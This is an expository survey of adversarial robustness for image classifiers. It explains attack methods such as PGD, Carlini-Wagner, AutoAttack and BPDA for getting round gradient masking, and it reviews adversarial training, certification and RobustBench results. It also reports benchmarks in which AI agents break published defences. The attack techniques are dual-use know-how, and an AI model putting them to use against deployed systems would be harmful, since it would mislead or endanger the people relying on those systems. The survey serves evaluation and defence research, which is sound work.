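As a formula, x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η·sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾))), where P is the projection. Take a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. Four steps upwards bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the value can come back down, a correction that FGSM has no chance to make. (Despite the word "descent", the attacker climbs the loss.)

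*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as the most popular white-box attack of the time and credits it to Kurakin and colleagues and Madry and colleagues. Its results depend on the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer rises. They say white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, but cite one case that took a million. An evaluator who stops after ten steps may therefore overestimate the model's robustness.

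### The Carlini–Wagner attack

An attack can also fail because of the usual loss, −log p, where p is the network's confidence in the correct class. The gradient of this loss shrinks as p approaches 1, and it is zero once the computer rounds p to exactly 1. A defender can cause this by multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000. The same class still has the highest score for every image, so the model is no safer, but PGD has no gradient to follow.

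This happens by accident in published models. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Their improved version of PGD, using the usual loss, reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%. Two other gradient-based attacks that avoid this loss reduced it to about 41%.

In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed an attack that works with the scores before softmax. Write z_y for the score of the correct class and z_i for the others. The margin z_y − max z_i is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. In its untargeted form, the ℓ2 attack minimises

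‖δ‖2² + c · max(z_y − max z_i, 0)

It proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a value for the constant c.
2. Minimise the sum by gradient descent. While the model is right, the second term drives the correct class's score down towards its nearest rival. Once the model is wrong, that term is zero, and the first term shrinks the perturbation.
3. If the attack succeeded, try a smaller c. If it failed, try a larger one.
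4. After several rounds, keep the smallest perturbation that worked.

The attacker keeps each value of the altered image between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and searching over v. The attack resembles the original search by Szegedy and colleagues, but the margin gives a useful gradient even when the network is extremely confident.

Later attacks often use the margin as the loss in PGD. Croce and Hein compared the margin with the usual loss on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Under the best standard PGD settings, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.42% with the margin.

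### The four parts of AutoAttack

With so many settings to choose, two papers could report very different figures for the same model. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove the choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size. The step starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent moves raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best image found so far.
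- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, this divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 7 and 4 the ratio is 3/6, and it stays 3/6 if the defender multiplies every score by 1,000. The attack aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image, and moves towards it.
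- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Several attacks are needed because any one of them can fail completely on a particular model. One CIFAR-10 model, whose designers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy, had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR.

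Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### Attacks without gradients

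A black-box attacker can send images to the model but can't compute its gradient. If the model returns its confidence in each class, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one value in the image slightly and measuring how the confidence changes. Doing this for every value of a CIFAR-10 image takes at least 3,072 extra queries per step, so many attacks test random directions instead.

If the model returns only a label, an attacker can use the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Carlini and colleagues report that it often finds perturbations about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries. More than 100,000 queries is not unusual for black-box attacks. An attacker can avoid most queries by attacking a substitute model and relying on the perturbations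 to transfer to the target.

Evaluators use black-box attacks mainly to check white-box ones. An attacker who knows the model can do everything that a less informed attacker can, so if a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, the white-box attack is not working properly.

### Gradient masking

The most common reason for such a failure is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD never moves from its starting point, and the model appears robust. But larger changes within the budget still move pixels from one level to the next, and some combination of them may make the network misclassify the image.

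*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within each defence's own threat model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the three kinds of masking the paper found, each of which has a remedy.

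| Kind of masking | How it arises | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding | Run the real step forwards, but use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence randomly changes the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
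| Exploding or vanishing gradients | The defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next, many times over | Rewrite the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop |

Attackers can get around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence cleans up an image and returns nearly the same image, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. Against randomised defences, averaging gradients over random draws is effective. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step against a randomised CIFAR-10 model and measured a robust accuracy of 26.3%, compared with the published 52.8%.

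Athalye and his co-authors also listed five warning signs of masked gradients, which reappear in the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
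- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

All of these point to a faulty attack. For example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If a paper reports good accuracy at that budget, its attack was too weak.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask gradients without showing these five expected signs. They object that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test.

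### Adaptive attacks

In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to go beyond a checklist and use an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Existing attacks with default settings worked against earlier models, but a new defence may stop them for reasons unrelated to robustness.

Research practice makes defences likely to be overrated. The people who propose a defence usually also test it, and a bug in their attack produces the same high score as a real improvement. Few others check the result. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones. Re-evaluation is also slow. In the study of the ICLR defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

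By 2020 many papers included adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences that had appeared at leading conferences and whose designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively, and circumvented them all. They concluded that an evaluator has to work out why a defence might stop an attack and then build the simplest attack that avoids the obstacle. AutoAttack cannot do this, because it runs the same way on every model.

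### How RobustBench scores models

RobustBench deals with this limit by publishing both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known robust accuracy for each model. The best known accuracy is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation, and it determines the ranking. Another column marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. The leaderboard also restricts which models may enter, to keep out defences that merely disable gradient attacks.

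For most entries on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, the two figures are identical or differ by less than 0.1 points. These are mostly adversarially trained networks of ordinary design. The differences are larger for networks with an unusual added component, as in the following entries from a copy of the leaderboard stored in April 2026.

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Best known for the model it builds on |
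|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies a network that has already been through adversarial training. It computes the mean of each internal feature channel over the training images, and the modified network replaces any feature close to its mean with the mean itself. This is meant to block small variations that attackers can exploit but that carry little information about the image. The modified network's robust accuracy of 75.28% was a record under AutoAttack.

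The replacement step is flat near the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, and they ran two more tests on a smaller network. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, accuracy was 60.30% with MeanSparse and 57.37% without it. They also designed an adaptive attack that penalises changes to the features MeanSparse would block. This attack lowered the MeanSparse network's accuracy only from 53.89% to 53.56%, which was still above the unmodified network's 51.56%. They concluded that most of the improvement was real.

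The RobustBench evaluation used both versions of APGD with BPDA, which gives the flat step a usable gradient. The record model's robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network it was built on. The other MeanSparse entry also fell below its original network. The automatic warning for possibly unreliable AutoAttack results missed both models.

Stable Neural ODE adds a component based on differential equations to an existing network. Its advantage disappeared under an even simpler attack, in which the evaluators made adversarial examples for the existing network and tested the defended model on them.

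k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input alter which activations survive, so the network's output jumps and its gradient is a poor guide. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. When Croce and Hein tested it, APGD-CE left 39.99%, but Square Attack left only 20.44%. A black-box attack had beaten a white-box one, which is one of the five warning signs. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts, together with APGD-CE, later brought the figure down from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues included this defence among their thirteen, and their adaptive attack left a different network using it with 0.16%.

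### Testing and automating the attacks

Even a well-known attack can fail because of a programming error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks with the same limit on computation. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best combined result of all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD scored 90.9%, while another's scored 26%. The causes of such differences include the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer who used the weaker version could overestimate a model's robustness without making a mistake.

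*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced AutoAttack's manually designed combination of attacks with one chosen by a program. Scionis and colleagues also automate the choice, starting from a pool of attacks that look for the smallest perturbation. Their program repeatedly adds the attack that brings the largest improvement per query, up to a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

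With 12,000 queries at the standard ℓ2 budgets, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and gave a robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. Under ℓ∞ it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack gave the lower robust accuracy by 0.2 points on average. This close agreement between different sets of attacks suggests that the ℓ∞ figures for adversarially trained models are nearly as low as current gradient attacks can make them. Masking remains a problem because, as Scionis and colleagues note, their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and so cannot fairly test defences that hide the gradient.

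Breaking those defences has required an expert to read the code and design an attack, and researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do this. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those from real research, where the code is much messier. Those figures date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026.

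## Defences by adversarial training and by proof

Designers of a defence have to show that a model gives the correct answer throughout the norm ball. They can run the strongest attack the threat model allows and count the test images the model still classifies correctly, or they can prove for each image that no successful perturbation exists. If a model has 60% accuracy under attack and proofs succeed for 40% of the test images, its robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

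Most models that do well under attack do so because of adversarial training, which Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, calls "the most reliable known defense".

### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed minimising the worst loss in the ball around each image instead:

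min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Training approximates the inner maximum with PGD. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of, say, 128 images with their labels.
2. Change every pixel value by a random amount of up to 8/255, so that the attack starts at a random point in the ball.
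3. Run ten PGD steps against the network's current weights.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, update the weights once, and discard the perturbed images.

Each weight update changes the network, so the next batch needs a new attack. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update. Training with ten attack steps therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training.

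Madry and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 87% of unaltered test images and about 46% when PGD was used to attack them. Their defence was one of the two from ICLR 2018 in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found no reliance on masked gradients.

A weakness of the formula is that the attacker and defender share one loss. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a confidence of 0.40 and two rivals with 0.30 each, while another leaves the correct class with 0.45 and a single rival with 0.55. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second changes the answer. An attacker who maximises the loss picks the first, and the network then trains on it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) therefore recasts adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game in which the attacker maximises the lead of a wrong class, while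 the defender still minimises the usual loss.

### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

A model can fail under attack because it was wrong about the image to begin with, or because it was right but only narrowly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without any perturbation. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where the answer changes. If a model gets 15 of 100 images wrong, and another 30 are right but within ε of the boundary, its robust error is the sum of the two, 45%.

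Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. For two classes, with labels y of −1 and +1 and a score f(x) whose sign is the answer, it minimises

E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

The function φ is a loss that grows as its argument falls. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises a network whose score at some nearby point x′ disagrees with its score at x, which pushes the boundary away from the data. This second term doesn't use the label, so it penalises inconsistency even where the network is wrong. A smaller value of the constant λ puts more weight on consistency.

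The paper illustrates the tension with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has natural and robust errors of 50%, since it is wrong on half the inputs and perturbations never change its answer. The trade-off arises because the classes are so close together that a perturbation within the budget can move an input from one to the other. This violates the assumption that labels stay constant within the ball, so the example does not show whether the same trade-off is unavoidable when classifying photographs.

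TRADES reached about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack, whereas the defences surveyed by Athalye and his co-authors had reached at most about 47%. AutoAttack later lowered the TRADES figure to about 53%, a modest correction by the standards of the field. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with around 2,000 submissions.

### Overfitting and the need for more images

Adversarially trained networks get worse on test images if they train for too long, which standard networks usually don't. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak matched the gains of nearly all the newer training methods, including TRADES, which suggests that some of the apparent progress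 between 2017 and 2020 came from differences in when training was stopped.

One explanation is that robustness takes more data. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues analysed the simple task of telling apart two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. In one setting, a single example was enough for good ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations needed a number of examples that grew roughly as √d.

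CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers looked for more. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the web and labelled them with a standard classifier. Later work generated the images instead. Zekai Wang and colleagues trained on up to 50 million pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and in 2023 reported 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their generator was trained on the original 50,000 photographs, so it added no new real-world data. It probably helps because the classifier rarely trains on the same picture twice and cannot memorise its perturbed versions. Others have since fitted scaling laws to this kind of training.

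### The sudden failure of one-step training

Replacing the ten PGD steps with a single one, as in FGSM, saves computation. This often works until, partway through training, the network abruptly loses its robustness to every attack except the one it trains on. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

Pan trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training images. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero.

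The collapse ends in gradient masking, where the one-step attack no longer finds harmful perturbations, so the network is in effect training on clean images. A three-step attack with small steps doesn't reveal the problem either, since robust accuracy measured with this attack rose to 86% during the collapse.

Training does not recover by itself because the collapse barely changes the training loss. Pan interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. The running average stayed robust throughout, so a possible remedy is to test the network with PGD after each epoch and reset the weights to their running average if robustness has dropped.

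Resetting combined with a modified training loss reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and none of the four runs collapsed. Without the resets, half the runs had collapsed. On CIFAR-100, the combination slightly beat the multi-step method it was compared with, using about half the computation. Resetting does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the average also drifts there.

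### Proof by bound propagation

However good the training, accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A certified defence proves that the network's answer is constant across the ball. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) survey 39 verification methods in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* and judge them by two standards from program analysis. A method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A certificate needs soundness, but most methods that scale to larger networks give up completeness, so they sometimes fail to certify a safe image.

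The simplest of them is interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest value.

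Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). It outputs "cat" if the score h₁ − h₂ is positive.

| Quantity | Range at ε = 0.1 | Range at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Score, from the intervals | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.4 to 1.6 |
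| Score, true range | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.4 |

At ε = 0.1 the lowest possible score is 0.4, so the answer is certainly "cat". At ε = 0.3 the proof fails because the lower bound is −0.4, although the true score never drops below 0.2. That bound combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.3, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.9, and no single input can have both values. The excess width in the intervals builds up from layer to layer, and in a deep network with ordinary training the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything.

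Designers therefore train networks to keep the intervals narrow, or use tighter methods that track how neurons depend on one another. According to Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, these techniques restrict the choice of architecture and need too much time and memory for complex models and high-dimensional data.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It builds a new classifier from the old one by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifying each copy and returning the most common answer. The ℓ2 radius within which that answer cannot change is

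r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class under the noise, p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.10. Then Φ⁻¹(p₁) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) = −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, which exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.15, the radius would be only 0.47.

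This is because moving an image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A perturbation of length 0.5 moves the cloud by one standard deviation. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the leading class from 0.90 to 0.61, which correspond to 1.28 and 0.28 standard deviations on the normal curve. Even then, the class keeps its majority until the shift reaches 0.64.

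The method estimates the probabilities from samples and allows for sampling error. If the classifier gives all 1,000 noisy copies the same label, p₁ is at least about 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.23. Certifying a larger radius requires more samples or more noise, but more noise also makes the images harder to classify.

The certificate is probabilistic because the sampling procedure can err. At 99.9% confidence, the probability that it produces a false certificate is at most 0.1%. If the certificate is true, all perturbations within the radius, not just 99.9% of them, fail to change the prediction. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original network may be as fragile as before.

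### Certified and tested accuracy compared

On the standard tasks, the best certified accuracy is well below the best accuracy under attack. The first two rows below give CIFAR-10 results published between 2022 and 2026. The third row uses a distance meant to reflect human perception.

| Allowed change on CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | about 40% | 73.7% |
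| ℓ2, 0.5 | about 65% | about 85% |
| Perceptual distance | 40.5% | 9.8% |

The 40% in the top row belongs to SortNet, a 2022 design whose structure limits how fast its output can change. Its clean accuracy was only about 55%. The 73.7% is the best known robust accuracy of the leading network in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench. In the second row, the certified model uses randomised smoothing with a diffusion model that removes the noise before classification. The columns compare different models, and certified models give up flexibility to make a proof possible, so the difference between the columns reflects more than what the proofs failed to establish.

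*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* cites the result in the third row, where the order is reversed. The certified model, which labels a picture by its nearest stored example, also had higher clean accuracy, at 80.3% against 71.6% for an adversarially trained network. A certified model can therefore outperform an adversarially trained one when its structure suits the distance. However, the perceptual distance is itself the output of a neural network, and the guarantee is meaningful only to the extent that this distance is.

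### What a certificate leaves uncovered

Mangal and colleagues value certification because it ends the cycle in which each new attack breaks the previous defence. Cullen and colleagues reply that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that calling it a guarantee may lead users to drop other precautions.

A certificate shows only that a model's answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong. A model that gave every input the same label would be certified on every input. An attacker can also push an image so far into the wrong class that the altered image is certified too. Researchers avoid this problem by counting an image only if the certified answer matches its known label. A deployed system has no such label, so the certificate does not show whether someone has already tampered with the input.

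A certificate also holds only for its own norm. An ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d for an image with d values. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 radius of 0.64 computed above therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 3/255, well below the usual 8/255. The certificate does not cover backdoors, theft of the model, or most rotations and shifts.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by revealing where searching is pointless, and recommend showing them only to people with trusted access. That advice is sensible but does not weaken the proofs, which already hold against an attacker who knows everything. Most of the paper's case concerns how people present and use certificates, and it does not refute Mangal and colleagues' claim for an attacker who stays within the stated ball and starts from a correctly classified image.

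### Purification and detection

Some defences act on the input rather than the classifier, so they can protect an existing network without retraining it. Purification tries to remove the perturbation before classification, for example by adding noise and letting a diffusion model restore the image. Detection uses a separate test to reject suspicious inputs.

Both have often failed against adaptive attacks. Against a purifier, the attacker can use BPDA and average over the purifier's random choices. Against a detector, the attacker adds a term to the loss that rewards a normal-looking score. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors in this way. Purifiers based on diffusion models are harder to attack because gradients through their many steps take a lot of memory, and weak approximations flattered the early results. One such purifier had a reported robust accuracy of about 71% on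 CIFAR-10, which a stronger attack in 2023 reduced to below 50%. (The same kind of denoiser inside randomised smoothing does yield a valid proof, because the proof does not depend on anyone's attack.)

Breaking such defences also depends less and less on experts. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al.) reports that its strongest ensemble of AI agents broke 37% of defences from real research, up from 13% for the March 2025 agent.

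### Recent attempts at better training

Several recent methods are designed to replace the inner attack with something that needs less computation. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* starts from a theorem about a network that feeds its output into a simpler classifier. If the network stretches distances near an image by at most a factor L, and the classifier withstands changes of size ε in the network's output, then the whole model withstands changes of size ε/L in the image. For example, if L = 5 and ε = 1, the model withstands changes of size 0.2.

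To keep L small, training adds random noise to the images and penalises the network wherever it stretches distances too much. This takes much less computation than running PGD, but random samples rarely hit the worst direction, so the paper claims no certificate. On MNIST, its best model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, where the accuracy of the unconstrained models collapsed. In 2017, Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had kept about 89% at the larger budget of 0.3.

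*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can invent better training methods. One of its 140 tasks is ℓ∞ adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An agent may rewrite the training loss and the attack used during training, but not the data, the architecture, the optimiser or the attacks used for scoring. The agent sees the code of five baselines, including Madry and colleagues' method and TRADES, and can run at most three tests before it submits.

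Expert reviewers described two of the five entries in detail and called GPT-5.4's method the most distinctive. Its training attack maximised the usual loss plus a term for the lead of the strongest wrong class, and its training loss gave more weight to images that the network classified by a narrow margin. It was the only one of the five methods to account for the margin explicitly. Qwen 3.6 Plus modified TRADES to give more weight to images on which the network was unsure under attack. Its entry was the best of the five on both CIFAR datasets and the worst on MNIST.

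Lyu and colleagues report average scores across the benchmark's eight trustworthy-learning tasks, including this one. The best human methods scored 45.6, GPT-5.4 scored 39.4, and the other four models scored between 26.2 and 33.5. Across the whole benchmark, the reviewers found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines they had seen, and both entries here fit that pattern. Stronger models had replaced all five by late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents could do on the task.

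## How large the gap between clean and robust accuracy is

The leading CIFAR-10 network in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.71% when an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255. How far it falls short depends on the comparison, and papers often mix up three of them:

- The robustness gap is a model's clean accuracy minus its own robust accuracy. For this network it is 20.0 points.
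- The accuracy cost is the clean accuracy of a standard model minus that of a robust model on the same task. RobustBench's standard network scores 94.78%, so the cost is 1.1 points.
- The distance to human performance is how much better people do on the attacked images. One small study puts it at about 17 points.

A model can have a small robustness gap and still be inaccurate. One network on the leaderboard, designed for certification, scores 44.73% on clean images and 32.64% under attack. Its gap of 12.1 points is much smaller than the leader's, but its clean accuracy is 50 points lower than a standard network's.

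### The record on CIFAR-10

The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table compares it with earlier entries, including one from 2020 by Sven Gowal and colleagues. All robust accuracies are for ℓ∞ changes of up to about 8/255. The last column uses RobustBench's standard network as the reference.

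| Entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robustness gap (points) | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 94.78% | 0.00% | 94.8 | – |
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 | 7.6 |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.8 | 9.9 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.2 | 5.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2 | 3.7 |
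| Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 | 1.5 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 | 1.1 |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between the 2017 and 2020 entries and by 8 points over the next four years. TRADES gained robustness but lost clean accuracy. The later entries improved on both, but they also used far more images, and the leader used a much larger network than the standard one. A standard network of the same size, trained on the same images, might well score above 94.78%, so the last column probably understates the accuracy lost to robustness.

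*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of generated training images in an experiment with a vision transformer, a type of network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Adversarially trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, the network reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under PGD. With nine generated images for every original one, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. The generated images raised both figures by about 17 points, so the gap between them barely changed.

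Wu and colleagues also varied the weight that TRADES gives to consistent answers. As they raised it from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%. Poorly chosen settings may therefore explain part of the loss of clean accuracy in published models.

Their largest transformer scored 95.76% on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack, higher than the leaderboard's best network on both measures. But its robustness gap is slightly wider, at 20.8 points, because its clean accuracy improved more than its robust accuracy.

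This transformer is not on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on CIFAR-10, and the newest RobustBench entries of any kind date from 2024. The two years without a new leader may reflect a lack of submissions as much as a lack of progress. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for instance, reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its method uses a diffusion model's internal features during training as well as the images it generates.

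### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. The RobustBench leader, again by Zekai Wang and colleagues, scores 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack, a gap of 32.6 points. A much smaller network from 2020, at the bottom of the table, scores 53.83% and 18.95%, a gap of 34.9 points. The newer network's clean accuracy is 21 points higher and its robust accuracy is 24 points higher, so the gap has barely narrowed.

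The entry MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate one. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher than the leader's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. Most users would probably prefer MixedNUTS to the leader, even though its robustness gap is almost 9 points wider, at 41.3 points.

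The top ImageNet network in the May 2026 model tables from Croce and colleagues has 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. This gap of 18.9 points is smaller than on CIFAR-10, but the attacker's budget of 4/255 is only half as large. The network also has higher clean accuracy than the standard network in the same table, which scores 76.52%, because the standard network is a ResNet-50, an older and smaller design. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table scores 64.02% on clean images and 34.96% under attack, so for that architecture adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 12.5 points.

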